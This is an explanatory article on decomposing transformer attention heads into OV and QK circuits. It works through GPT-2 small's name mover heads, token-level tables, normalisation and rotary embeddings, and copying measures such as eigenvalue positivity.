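# OV and QK decomposition of attention heads: testing what a head copies and where it attends

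## What an attention head does and how it splits into two paths

An attention head is the component of a transformer, the neural network design behind almost all current language models, that moves information from one position in a text to another. For each position, the query-key (QK) pair of weight matrices determines how much weight every earlier position gets, and the output-value (OV) pair determines what information the head carries over from the positions that get weight. A researcher can multiply the two matrices in each pair together and study the product separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out this decomposition in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), though they point out that much of the mathematics was already explicit or implicit in earlier papers.

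The decomposition matters because interpretability researchers often make claims such as "this head copies a person's name to the end of the sentence". This combines a claim about where the head attends with a claim about what it writes, and either could be true without the other.

### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector of d_model numbers (768 in GPT-2 small), and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector the model keeps at each position. Every layer adds its output to this vector.

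Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at each position into logits, which are unnormalised scores for each token in the vocabulary as the next token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials.

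Layers only add to the residual stream, so the final logits can be written as a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes this sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. We can therefore ask how much a single head adds to the logit of a single word. Embeddings, MLPs and the unembedding all work within one position, so information can move from one word to another only through an attention head.

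### The steps inside one head

x_j denotes the residual stream vector at position j. The position a head reads from is the source, and the position it writes to is the destination. A head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each project a residual stream vector down to size d_head, which is much smaller (64 in GPT-2 small). W_O projects a vector of size d_head back up to full size. For a destination i, the computation runs as follows.

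1. The head computes a query at the destination, q_i = W_Q x_i, and a key and a value at every source, k_j = W_K x_j and v_j = W_V x_j.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key. This number, q_i · k_j, is the attention score of the pair.
3. It divides the scores by √d_head and applies a softmax over the allowed sources, which are the destination itself and everything before it. The results are the attention weights A_ij. They are positive and sum to one.
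4. It averages the values with these weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
5. It multiplies by the output matrix and adds the result, h_i = W_O r_i, to the residual stream at the destination.

Step 3 divides by a constant (8 in GPT-2 small), which changes how sharply the head concentrates its attention but not the ranking of the sources.

Textbooks usually describe the last step as stacking the r_i of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, so the product becomes a sum of terms W_O r_i. The two descriptions give identical results, but the second makes it clear that each head in a layer contributes independently of the others.

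### Multiplying out the two paths

Now substitute the definition of the value into steps 4 and 5. The attention weights are plain numbers, so W_O can move inside the sum:

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij (W_V x_j) = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The value and output matrices appear only as a product, W_OV = W_O W_V, called the OV matrix. It maps the residual stream at the source position to what the head writes at the destination, before the attention weight scales it.

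The same substitution in step 2 gives

q_i · k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j

and the query and key matrices also appear only as a product, the QK matrix W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. It is a bilinear form: it takes two vectors, one from the destination and one from the source, and returns a single score. The whole head then fits in two lines:

A_ij = softmax over j ≤ i of ( x_i^T W_QK x_j / √d_head )

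h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

The OV and QK products are useful for analysis but inefficient for running a model. Each is a d_model by d_model matrix, with about 590,000 entries in GPT-2 small, compared with about 98,000 in its two factors combined.

W_OV and W_QK are both 768 by 768, but each has rank at most d_head, which is 64 here. The OV path passes through the 64 numbers of the value vector, so it discards at least 704 of the 768 dimensions of a source vector and writes to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Likewise, the attention score depends on at most 64 dimensions of the destination vector and at most 64 of the source vector. The part of x_j that affects how much attention it receives need not overlap with the part the head copies, so a head can attend to a position for one reason and copy something else from it. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token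 and copy the token that followed it, depend on this.

The individual coordinates of a head's queries, keys and values have no fixed meaning, because the weights that produce them can change without affecting what the head does. For any invertible d_head by d_head matrix M, replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with the inverse transpose of M times W_K changes the queries and keys but leaves the product W_Q^T W_K the same. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves in a short lemma that all scores and attention weights therefore stay the same. Similarly, replacing W_V with M W_V and W_O with W_O M^-1 leaves the product W_O W_V the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) concludes that these two products determine a head's behaviour and treats them as its canonical description.

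This matters when measuring the factors instead of the products. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplied each head's query weights by a constant and divided its key weights by the same constant, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. He then ranked heads by the size of their gradients, a common way of judging which ones a model can do without. In 66 comparisons on text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three. In the largest of his pruning tests, two versions of a sentiment classifier that had made identical predictions lost partly different heads, leaving one with 50.92% accuracy and the other with 94.84%. A measure defined on W_OV or W_QK avoids this particular error because the rescaling doesn't change either product.

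Some newer architectures differ from GPT-2 in two ways that affect this decomposition. Many models encode position by rotating the queries and keys (rotary embeddings). This rules out most choices of M on the QK side, and a single fixed W_QK no longer gives the score at every distance. Some models share keys and values among a group of heads, so a change of coordinates has to cover the whole group.

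The formulas above leave out two features of the model, biases and layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues note that biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, can be absorbed into the weights by giving every vector an extra coordinate that always equals one. In layer normalisation, before each head reads the residual stream, the model subtracts the mean of the vector at each position, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. All of this except the division is a fixed operation that can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The division multiplies the vector at each position by a positive number that depends on the input. So x_j in the formulas stands for the normalised vector, and a reading of the raw weights is correct only up to that factor.

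### Why the halves can be studied apart

An attention head is not a linear function of its input, because x determines both the vectors being summed and, through the softmax, their weights. All the nonlinearity is in the attention weights, which Elhage and colleagues show with a thought experiment. Suppose we run the model on a text and record every attention weight, then run it again with the weights fixed at those values, regardless of the new scores. In the second run the A_ij are constants, so h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j is linear. Doubling the vector at a source doubles that source's contribution, and the contributions of different sources add up. In a model with attention layers and no MLPs, fixing the weights also makes the logits a linear function of the tokens, if we ignore layer normalisation. GPT-2 has MLPs, which are nonlinear, so in GPT-2 the argument holds for each head but not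 for the whole model.

Because the OV and QK paths can be analyzed separately, a researcher can use W_OV x_j to calculate what the head would write if it put all its attention on token j, without knowing whether it ever attends to that token. Similarly, W_QK can be used to find which source token scores highest from a given destination, regardless of what the head writes. In an actual run, the OV output is multiplied by the attention weight, so even a strong OV effect contributes little when that weight is 0.01.

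The separation also limits what a head can do. The destination token affects the head's output only through the attention weights, so if two destinations attend equally to the same source token, that token adds the same amounts to the logits at both.

The effect is easy to see in one-layer models without MLPs. Elhage and colleagues describe each head of such a model as a collection of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "source … destination, next token", in which the source and destination tokens together raise the probability of the next token. In one example, "Israel" followed later by "K" raises the probability of "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. The head stores this pattern as two separate links, source to destination in its QK path and source to next token in its OV path, as if a function f(a, b, c) had to take the form f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c).

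Suppose one head has to support both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" with weight α from "in" and weight β from "at", and full attention to "keep" would add m to the logit of "mind" and b to the logit of "bay". After "in", the head adds αm to "mind" and αb to "bay". After "at", it adds βm and βb. The head promotes both phrases only if α, β, m and b are all positive, and then it also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head adds α(m − b) more to "mind" than to "bay" after "in", and β(m − b) more after "at". These differences have the same sign, so whichever word the head boosts more after "in", it also boosts more after "at".

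Elhage and colleagues call such errors bugs. They found them frequently and suspect that the benefits to the model still outweigh the harm, which they did not measure. In deeper models, other heads and the MLPs can correct the mistake, and the vector at "keep" may hold much more than the word itself by the time a head reads it. In every head at every layer, the destination can still only scale a source's contribution, not change its direction.

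### The indirect object task in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, and the best-known claims about individual heads in it come from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied one narrow task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete an unfinished sentence about two people. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". Four positions matter:

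| Label | Token in the example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| IO | Mary | the indirect object, and the right answer |
| S1 | John (first occurrence) | the subject, at its first mention |
| S2 | John (second occurrence) | the subject, repeated in the main clause |
| END | to | the last token, where the model makes its prediction |

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 names. They put the indirect object first in some sentences and second in others, so that a rule like "take the first name" would not work. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the subject's name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

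They attributed the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. They called the three heads at its end, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, name mover heads. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. The hypothesis has two parts: these heads attend from END to the correct name, and they copy whatever they attend to.

Other heads in the same model show that the two parts can vary separately. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 copy names, but they attend about equally to IO and S1, so they raise the logits of both the right name and the wrong one. Someone who looked only at attention patterns would mistake 10.7 for a name mover, and someone who tested only for copying would mistake 10.2 for one.

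So testing the claim that a head is a name mover requires two comparisons. The first is whether W_OV, applied to the vector at IO, raises the logit of "Mary" more than the logit of "John". The second is whether W_QK, with the vector at END as destination, scores IO above S1 and S2. Both tests must be comparisons because adding a constant to all of a softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. A head that raised every name's logit by the same amount would not help the model choose between them, and a high attention score is meaningful only relative to the scores of the other sources. The second test is further complicated because the token at END is "to", which doesn't indicate which name is right, so whatever makes the head attend more to Mary must have reached END through earlier heads.

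### Interventions on the running model

A head's weights show what it would do under given conditions. Researchers find out what it contributes on real text by changing something inside the model while it runs and observing the output. Three kinds of intervention are common in this literature.

**Ablation** means replacing a component's output with an uninformative value and measuring how much the model's performance drops. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference texts. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, because later components may rely on that average as a constant and because zero ablation had given them noisy results.

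**Activation patching** runs the model on two prompts that differ in some chosen respect, such as which name is the indirect object, and copies an activation from the first run into the second. If only the first run shows the behaviour, this tests whether the activation is enough to restore it. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs that activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions can give quite different answers.

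**Path patching** restricts a patch to one route through the model. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it, whereas path patching lets the change reach only a chosen receiver, such as the logits or the queries of one later head. Wang and colleagues did this by holding all the other heads at their original outputs.

"Interpretability in the Wild" first identified the name movers by path patching. It replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits at END with the contribution that head makes in a sentence about three other people. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out because patching them sharply reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. This shows that these heads matter for the task. It doesn't show whether the drop comes from losing the right position or the right name, because the patch replaces A_ij and W_OV x_j together.

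## Turning a head's weights into tables over tokens

W_OV and W_QK act on residual stream vectors, whose individual coordinates have no obvious meaning. To compare "Mary" with "John", we need numbers attached to tokens. Multiplying them by the embedding and unembedding matrices turns each into a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues call the results the expanded OV and QK matrices, and Ferrando and colleagues call the OV product the full OV circuit. We call them the OV table and QK table here.

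### Reading columns and rows

The OV table is W_U W_OV W_E, which is easiest to read from right to left. W_E gives the vector for a source token, W_OV turns that vector into the head's output, and W_U turns the output into logits. Column i therefore lists how much the head adds to each logit when it attends only to token i. The row for "Mary" lists how much each possible source token would raise or lower the logit of "Mary".

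The QK table is W_E^T W_QK W_E. Its rows are destination tokens, its columns are source tokens, and each entry is the pair's attention score. The softmax normalizes each row over the source tokens that occur in the text, so only differences within a row matter. As Elhage and colleagues point out, scores from different destinations aren't comparable, and there is no clearly right way to put them on one scale.

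Some papers write vectors as rows instead of columns, which transposes the OV table but leaves the QK table unchanged. For example, each row of the OV table in Ferrando and colleagues' notation holds the effects of one source token.

A toy head makes this concrete. Suppose the vocabulary is Mary, John and store, the residual stream has three dimensions, and W_E and W_U are both the identity matrix. Each token then has its own coordinate, and the two tables are simply W_OV and W_QK. The head has d_head = 2 and these value and output weights:

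W_V = [1 0 0; 0 1 0]

W_O = [2 0.5; 0.5 2; 0 0]

Semicolons separate the rows. W_V keeps the Mary and John coordinates and discards the third, and the product W_O W_V is the OV table:

| Logit | Attend to Mary | Attend to John | Attend to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| John | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| store | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full attention to Mary adds 2 to Mary's logit and 0.5 to John's, favoring the attended token by 1.5. Attention to "store" adds nothing to any logit.

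For the other path, let W_K equal W_V and let W_Q = [0 0 2; 0 0 1]. The QK table is then:

| Destination | Score of Mary | Score of John | Score of store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| John | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| store | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A row of zeros makes the head spread its attention evenly rather than switching it off. In the text "Mary John store", the last token's scores for the three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. Dividing by √2 and applying the softmax gives attention weights of 0.576, 0.284 and 0.140. The head adds 0.576 × 2 + 0.284 × 0.5 = 1.29 to Mary's logit and 0.86 to John's. Mary's lead of 0.44 equals the OV margin of 1.5 times 0.292, the difference between the attention weights on the two names. If the head attended equally to both names, that lead would be zero, however well the head copies.

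Some entries in tables from trained models reflect how the tokeniser splits words. GPT-2's tokeniser, like many others, attaches the preceding space to a word, so " Ralph" is a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that partly specialise in handling such splits. Such a head has a large QK entry in the row "R" and the column " Ralph", and a large OV entry in the column " Ralph" and the row "alph". Looking up a name in these tables therefore requires choosing the version with the right spacing.

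The cleanest tables come from models trained on one small task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer, one-head models to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models had no MLPs or biases, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. In the QK table, one rank-one component was about 620 times as large as the next. It was nearly constant across destinations and rose steadily with the source number, so increasing the source number by one multiplied its share of attention by about 3.4. In the OV table, the diagonal entry was larger than the others for every source number above about 7. Together, the tables show that the heads attend to the largest number and copy it. Splitting the models into tables also let Gross and colleagues prove an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average, with roughly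 four million times less computation than running every possible input.

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used the OV table to search larger models for heads that implement a given relation, such as country to capital. They listed token pairs that express the relation and measured the share of pairs in which the second token was among the highest entries for the first. If the share exceeded 15%, they classed the head as implementing the relation. They tested 20 relations in six models, without running any of the models on text.

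### Normalisation and biases

Between the toy head and GPT-2 stand several operations that the two products ignore. Layer normalisation is the most awkward. Written out for a residual stream vector x, it is

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / σ(x) + β

where σ(x) is the standard deviation, γ the learned scale, β the learned shift, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting the mean amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix C, which removes the component of x along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Multiplying by γ amounts to a fixed diagonal matrix. The value is therefore

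W_V LN(x) = (W_V diag(γ) C) x / σ(x) + W_V β

The part in brackets can permanently replace W_V, and W_V β is added to the biases. Researchers call this folding layer normalisation into the weights. The same method works for W_Q and W_K, and the scale and centring of the final normalisation fold into W_U. Only the division by σ(x) remains outside the weights.

The remaining factor, division by the standard deviation σ, affects the two tables differently. In the OV table, the source's σ divides a whole column by one positive number, and the final normalisation divides everything at a destination by another. Neither can change the sign of an entry or the order of entries within a column. In the QK table, the attention score becomes x_i^T W_QK x_j / (σ_i σ_j), where W_QK includes the folded weights. The destination's σ_i is the same across a row, so it only makes attention sharper or flatter.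 The source's σ_j varies between sources and can reorder them. For example, if two sources have raw scores of 6 and 5 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, dividing by σ_j gives 3 and 5.

For this reason, a QK table needs token vectors of standard length. In *Copy Suppression*, a study of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) scaled every query and key input to length √d_model to imitate the normalisation. The imitation is imperfect in later layers, where σ_j depends on everything that has accumulated at the source, not only on the token. Elhage and colleagues treat the division as a reweighting of all the routes that pass through a given normalisation, and warn that routes through different normalisations are hard to compare.

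Newer models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, a simpler version of layer normalisation. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as dropping the centring step and dividing by the root mean square. This leaves less to fold into the weights, and the scaling factor is still outside them.

Biases are easier. Because attention weights sum to one, a value bias b_V adds the same vector, W_O b_V, at every destination no matter where the head attends. It can favour one name over another, but it can't depend on which name the head read. On the other side, expanding the score with a query bias b_Q and a key bias b_K gives

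(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^T W_QK x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K

The last two terms are the same for every source, so the softmax cancels them and the key bias has no effect. The second term remains and favors some sources regardless of the destination. McDougall and colleagues left out both biases after checking that they barely changed the results for head 10.7, but a head with a large query bias would need the second term. Elhelo and Geva list the omission of the value and output biases as a limitation of their method. Many current models, including the Llama family, have no attention biases, so these extra terms are absent.

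Position leaves a similar remainder. GPT-2 adds a position vector p to each token's embedding e, so even in the first layer the score has four parts:

(e_i + p_i)^T W_QK (e_j + p_j) = e_i^T W_QK e_j + e_i^T W_QK p_j + p_i^T W_QK e_j + p_i^T W_QK p_j

The QK table holds only the token part of the score. A head that always attends to the previous token may have an unremarkable QK table, because its preference comes from the position terms. Gross and colleagues checked this in their number models by moving the average position vector into the token part and setting the remaining source-position part of the score to zero. Accuracy was essentially unchanged (99.93%). This is what one would hope to see in their task, where the order of the numbers is irrelevant, but it would be surprising in ordinary text.

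### Which vector stands for a token

The formula uses a token's raw embedding as input. This is correct for a head in the first layer but questionable in every later layer, because by layer 9 or 10 the vector at "Mary" contains the outputs of many other components.

Earlier studies of GPT-2 small found that when a circuit depends on which token is present, the first MLP's output is often a better guide to the token than the embedding. McDougall and colleagues tested this on 3,000 documents by subtracting the original embedding from the residual stream right after the first MLP added its output. The average loss, which measures prediction error, fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. This suggests that later layers get the token's identity almost entirely from the first MLP's output.

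They therefore replaced W_E with the "effective embedding." They computed it by passing each token through the first MLP, with the first attention layer's contribution removed so that no information from other tokens could enter, and using the outputs as the columns of a new input matrix. The MLP is nonlinear, but it acts on each token separately before the head reads anything, so the table still has one well-defined column per token. *Interpretability in the Wild* used the same MLP in its tests of the name movers. In a different model, *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) got better readings by adding the first MLP's output to the embedding than by using the embedding alone. One head in layer 16 mapped objects to their categories, and another copied its input.

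The effective embedding is an approximation. McDougall and colleagues tested it on head 10.7, in the 5% of cases where the head was most useful. For the tokens to which the head attended most, they kept only the part of its key input that lay along the effective embedding. Attention to these tokens had averaged 0.21, and the median change was a drop of 0.09. They then replaced the effective embedding with a richer vector, the one that reaches layer 10 when every position can attend only to itself and to a marker at the start of the text, and the median drop was 0.06. So some of the head's key input comes from later layers' processing of the token, and some comes from the surrounding text, which a table indexed by single tokens cannot contain.

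GPT-2 also has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so W_U = W_E^T. The direct route from embedding to unembedding, W_U W_E, is then W_E^T W_E, a symmetric matrix. If the model used only this route, it would have to raise the logit of "Obama" after "Barack" exactly as much as that of "Barack" after "Obama". It would also tend to predict that each token repeats, because the diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the embedding vectors. This may partly explain why GPT-2 small relies on the first MLP's version of a token, though McDougall and colleagues say only that tying may change how the model learns certain tasks.

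Tying also makes a strong diagonal ambiguous. Suppose a table uses unembedding vectors on the destination side, to represent predicted tokens, and embedding vectors on the source side. A large diagonal could mean that the head attends to the token being predicted. It could also mean that the head matches any vector with a similar one, since both sides hold the same vectors. To separate these explanations for head 10.7, McDougall and colleagues compared the diagonals of two tables. Both had effective embeddings on the source side, but the first had unembedding vectors on the destination side and the second had effective embeddings there too.

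Long token embeddings can also mislead, because they produce large entries whatever the head does. Elhelo and Geva instead ranked tokens by how much W_OV stretches their vectors, dividing the length after multiplication by the length before. In GPT-2 XL, the mappings they selected this way barely overlapped with the largest entries in the table, averaging 0.01 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. A list of a head's largest OV entries is therefore a poor summary of what the head does, even though the entries are correct.

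### Only the direct path

The OV table multiplies the head's output by W_U, as if nothing stood between the head and the logits. In a real model, later layers also read that output. Ferrando and colleagues show this with a two-layer model in which each layer has one head that reads only its own position, which leaves just the two OV matrices. In the notation used here the logits are

(W_U W_E + W_U W_OV¹ W_E + W_U W_OV² W_E + W_U W_OV² W_OV¹ W_E) t

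where t marks the input token. The OV table of the first head covers the second term. The fourth term, in which the second head moves on what the first one wrote, appears in neither head's table. Real models have many more such routes, and the ones through MLPs don't reduce to a matrix product.

How much this matters depends on the layer. McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated only the direct contribution of each head in GPT-2 small. In layers 0 to 8, this raised the loss by less than 0.05 for every head except 8.10. In layer 10, it raised the loss by more than 0.05 for ten of the twelve heads. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, where an OV table describes a route the model demonstrably uses. For a head in layer 2, the table may correctly describe a route that has little effect on the loss.

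Elhelo and Geva's survey had a similar result. They gave GPT-4o the strongest mappings of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B and asked whether it could see a pattern. In the middle and upper layers, it described one for 60–96% of the heads per layer, compared with 20–60% in the early and last layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads compute features for later layers to use, and these features may not correspond to anything in the output vocabulary. The percentages are rough, because in their human study GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether there was a pattern.

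### Working with 2.5 billion entries

GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens, so each table has about 2.5 billion entries. At four bytes each, one table takes 10 gigabytes, and the OV tables of all 144 heads would take about 1.5 terabytes. But every table passes through the head's 64-dimensional bottleneck, so its rank is at most 64 and nobody has to store it in full. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such a product in two factors, split at the narrowest point:

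A = W_U W_O (50,257 by 64) and B = W_V W_E (64 by 50,257)

A and B together hold 6.4 million numbers, or about 26 megabytes. Each entry of the OV table is the product of one row of A and one column of B, and computing a full column takes about three million multiplications. To rank the diagonal entry in every column, a program can compute the columns in batches and discard each batch after use. The QK table splits in the same way into W_Q W_E and W_K W_E. An effective embedding can replace W_E without changing the method.

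Some summary measures, such as the eigenvalues of the OV table that researchers use to measure copying, can be computed without computing any of the table's columns. If v is an eigenvector of the table AB with a nonzero eigenvalue λ, then ABv = λv. Multiplying both sides by B gives BA(Bv) = λ(Bv), so BA has the same eigenvalue. BA is only 64 by 64, and the remaining 50,193 eigenvalues of the large table are zero. In the toy head, with W_O as A and W_V as B, BA is [2 0.5; 0.5 2]. Its eigenvalues are 2.5 and 1.5, and the full three-by-three table has these two and a zero.

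The shortcut doesn't work for every measure. Elhage and colleagues later reported that their software had wrongly applied it to the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), which they used to measure how strongly one head's output feeds another. The error affected one diagram, and the corrected version showed more interaction between heads than they had first described. For example, if A is the column (1, 0) and B is the row (0, 1), then AB has a single nonzero entry and a norm of 1, while BA is zero. The norm of AB can still be computed using only 64 by 64 matrices, because its square is the trace of (A^T A)(B B^T).

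### Rotary position embeddings

Most of the results above come from models of GPT-2's generation. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key just before the dot product instead of adding position to the residual stream. *AdaRoPE* (2026) describes how the model groups the d_head coordinates into d_head/2 pairs and rotates pair f at position i by the angle iθ_f, where θ_f = b^(−2f/d_head) and b is usually 10,000. The dot product depends only on the difference between the query's and key's rotation angles, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens.

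In place of one QK matrix there is now one for each offset τ between destination and source:

W_QK(τ) = W_Q^T R_τ W_K

where R_τ is the rotation for that offset. The ordinary W_Q^T W_K is the case τ = 0, a token attending to itself. For any other pair, each rotated pair of coordinates contributes a_f cos(τθ_f) + b_f sin(τθ_f), where a_f and b_f depend only on the two tokens. An entry of the QK table thus becomes a curve over distance. A 64-dimensional head has 32 such pairs, so 64 numbers per token pair fix the whole curve. With b = 10,000, the fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 47,000, so the slow pairs behave almost like a fixed table over a few sentences. The factored storage survives, since a program can rotate one of the two factors for whichever offset it needs.

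A test like the "Mary" one must therefore use the names' actual distances from the end of the sentence. A rotary model scores Mary and John with different matrices because they are at different distances, so a head could score Mary higher at distance 12 and John higher at distance 5 even though the tokens are the same.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, analysed rotary weights this way in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They first trained a decomposition that splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces. The model needs only a few of these pieces on any token. Each pair of query and key pieces contributes one term to the attention score, and multiplying the two with R_τ in between shows how that term varies with distance. One pair in layer 1, active on nearly every token, interacts strongly at short offsets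 and weakly or negatively at longer ones, as attention to recent tokens requires. When they ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them, while ablating other query pieces in the layer made no visible difference. At longer offsets, the same query piece interacts most strongly with another key piece, which is active on punctuation, brackets and newlines.

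The weights alone don't determine whether a pair of pieces raises or lowers the score. That also depends on the signs of the pieces' typical activations, which Bushnaq and colleagues took from data (they call this cheating slightly). The pieces also span several heads, so in this model a single head's QK table shows only part of the mechanism that attends to recent tokens.

Some models rotate only part of each query and key. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the unrotated coordinates contribute a part of the score that doesn't depend on position. For that part, one QK table is valid at every distance.

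In standard rotary models, rotation does not affect the OV path, as *RoVE* (2026) states explicitly, so each head still has one OV table. The paper then proposes a design that rotates values too, which would change the OV matrix to W_O R_τ W_V.

### Query-key normalisation and grouped-query attention

Some models also normalise each query and key before taking their dot product, which keeps attention scores from growing too large. With RMSNorm and without rotation, the score becomes

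x_i^T W_Q^T Γ W_K x_j / ( rms(W_Q x_i) · rms(W_K x_j) )

where rms is the root mean square of a vector's coordinates and Γ is a diagonal matrix that holds the learned scales. With rotary embeddings, the rotation sits between the query's scales and the key's. The numerator is still a bilinear form, but the score as a whole is not, since doubling x_j no longer doubles it.

A table over tokens still works fairly well when each query and key is divided by its root mean square. The query's divisor is the same across a row, so it can't reorder the sources. The key's divisor can, but each column stands for a known vector, so a researcher can compute that divisor and apply it to the column. The σ_j of layer normalisation, which caused difficulty earlier, now cancels because it scales the key and its root mean square equally (apart from biases and a small constant that prevents division by zero).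 A later head is harder to analyse because its input is a sum of contributions from many components. The numerator still splits into one term for each contribution, but the divisor depends on all of them together, so removing one contribution changes the effect of the rest.

Grouped-query attention changes less. Several heads in a layer share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory, while each keeps its own query and output matrices. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) writes h for a query head and g for the group whose keys it uses, and notes that all heads apply the same rotations. Following that notation, head h has

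W_OV = W_O^h W_V^g and W_QK(τ) = (W_Q^h)^T R_τ W_K^g

Each head still has its own two tables, but the heads in a group all read from the same part of the source vector. If two of them attend to the same token, they receive the same value vector and can differ only in how they write it out.

Elhelo and Geva read the OV tables of the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 models, which combine rotary embeddings with grouped-query attention. Heads in the same group often implemented the same relation, or one promoted a word that another suppressed. To test whether the tables described the running model, they put the source words into short prompts and recorded which tokens each head promoted at the last position. For name copying in the 8-billion model, the score from the weights and the score from the running head had a correlation of 0.95 across heads. The correlation was 0.85 for mapping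 a country to its capital. For mapping a word to its last letter, it was 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt.

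## Measuring copying across the whole vocabulary

If a head copies whatever it attends to, every token should raise its own logit. These self-effects lie on the diagonal of the OV table. Several measures summarize them as one number per head, using only the weights. Elhage and colleagues discuss the main ones and say they found it hard to define copying.

### Four measures

Let M be the OV table and N the number of tokens.

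| Measure | Formula | What a high value detects | Value for a random head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue positivity | sum of the eigenvalues of M, divided by the sum of their absolute values | combinations of tokens that raise their own logits | about 0 |
| Trace | Σ M_ii | tokens that raise their own logits on average | positive or negative, equally often |
| Positive diagonal share | share of tokens i with M_ii > 0 | a majority of tokens that raise their own logits | about 0.5 |
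| Top-k share | share of tokens i for which M_ii is among the k largest entries in column i | tokens that raise their own logits more than almost any other | about k/N |

With k = 1, the top-k share counts a token only if it is raised more than any other token in its own column. A larger k can also count tokens that rank below near-copies of themselves, which differ in capitalisation or in the leading space.

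Eigenvalue positivity is the sum of M's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. An eigenvector of M is a weighted combination of tokens that M multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue λ. Its entries usually have both signs, so Elhage and colleagues suggest picturing two sets of tokens, such as singular and plural words. If λ is positive, tokens in each set raise the logits of their own set and lower those of the other. Positivity is 1 when every nonzero eigenvalue is a positive real number and −1 when every one is negative. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs a + bi and a − bi. Their imaginary parts cancel in the numerator, so each pair adds 2a to the numerator and 2√(a² + b²) to the denominator.

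The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Any square matrix can take the form M = Q T Q^-1, where T is upper triangular and has the eigenvalues of M on its diagonal. Moving a factor from the front of a product to the back leaves the trace unchanged, so tr(Q T Q^-1) = tr(T Q^-1 Q) = tr(T). Therefore

tr(M) = Σ M_ii = Σ λ_i

and positivity is the trace divided by Σ|λ_i|. It always has the same sign as the average diagonal entry. In the toy head with Mary, John and store, the diagonal entries are 2, 2 and 0, and the eigenvalues are 2.5, 1.5 and 0. Both sum to 4, and positivity is 1.

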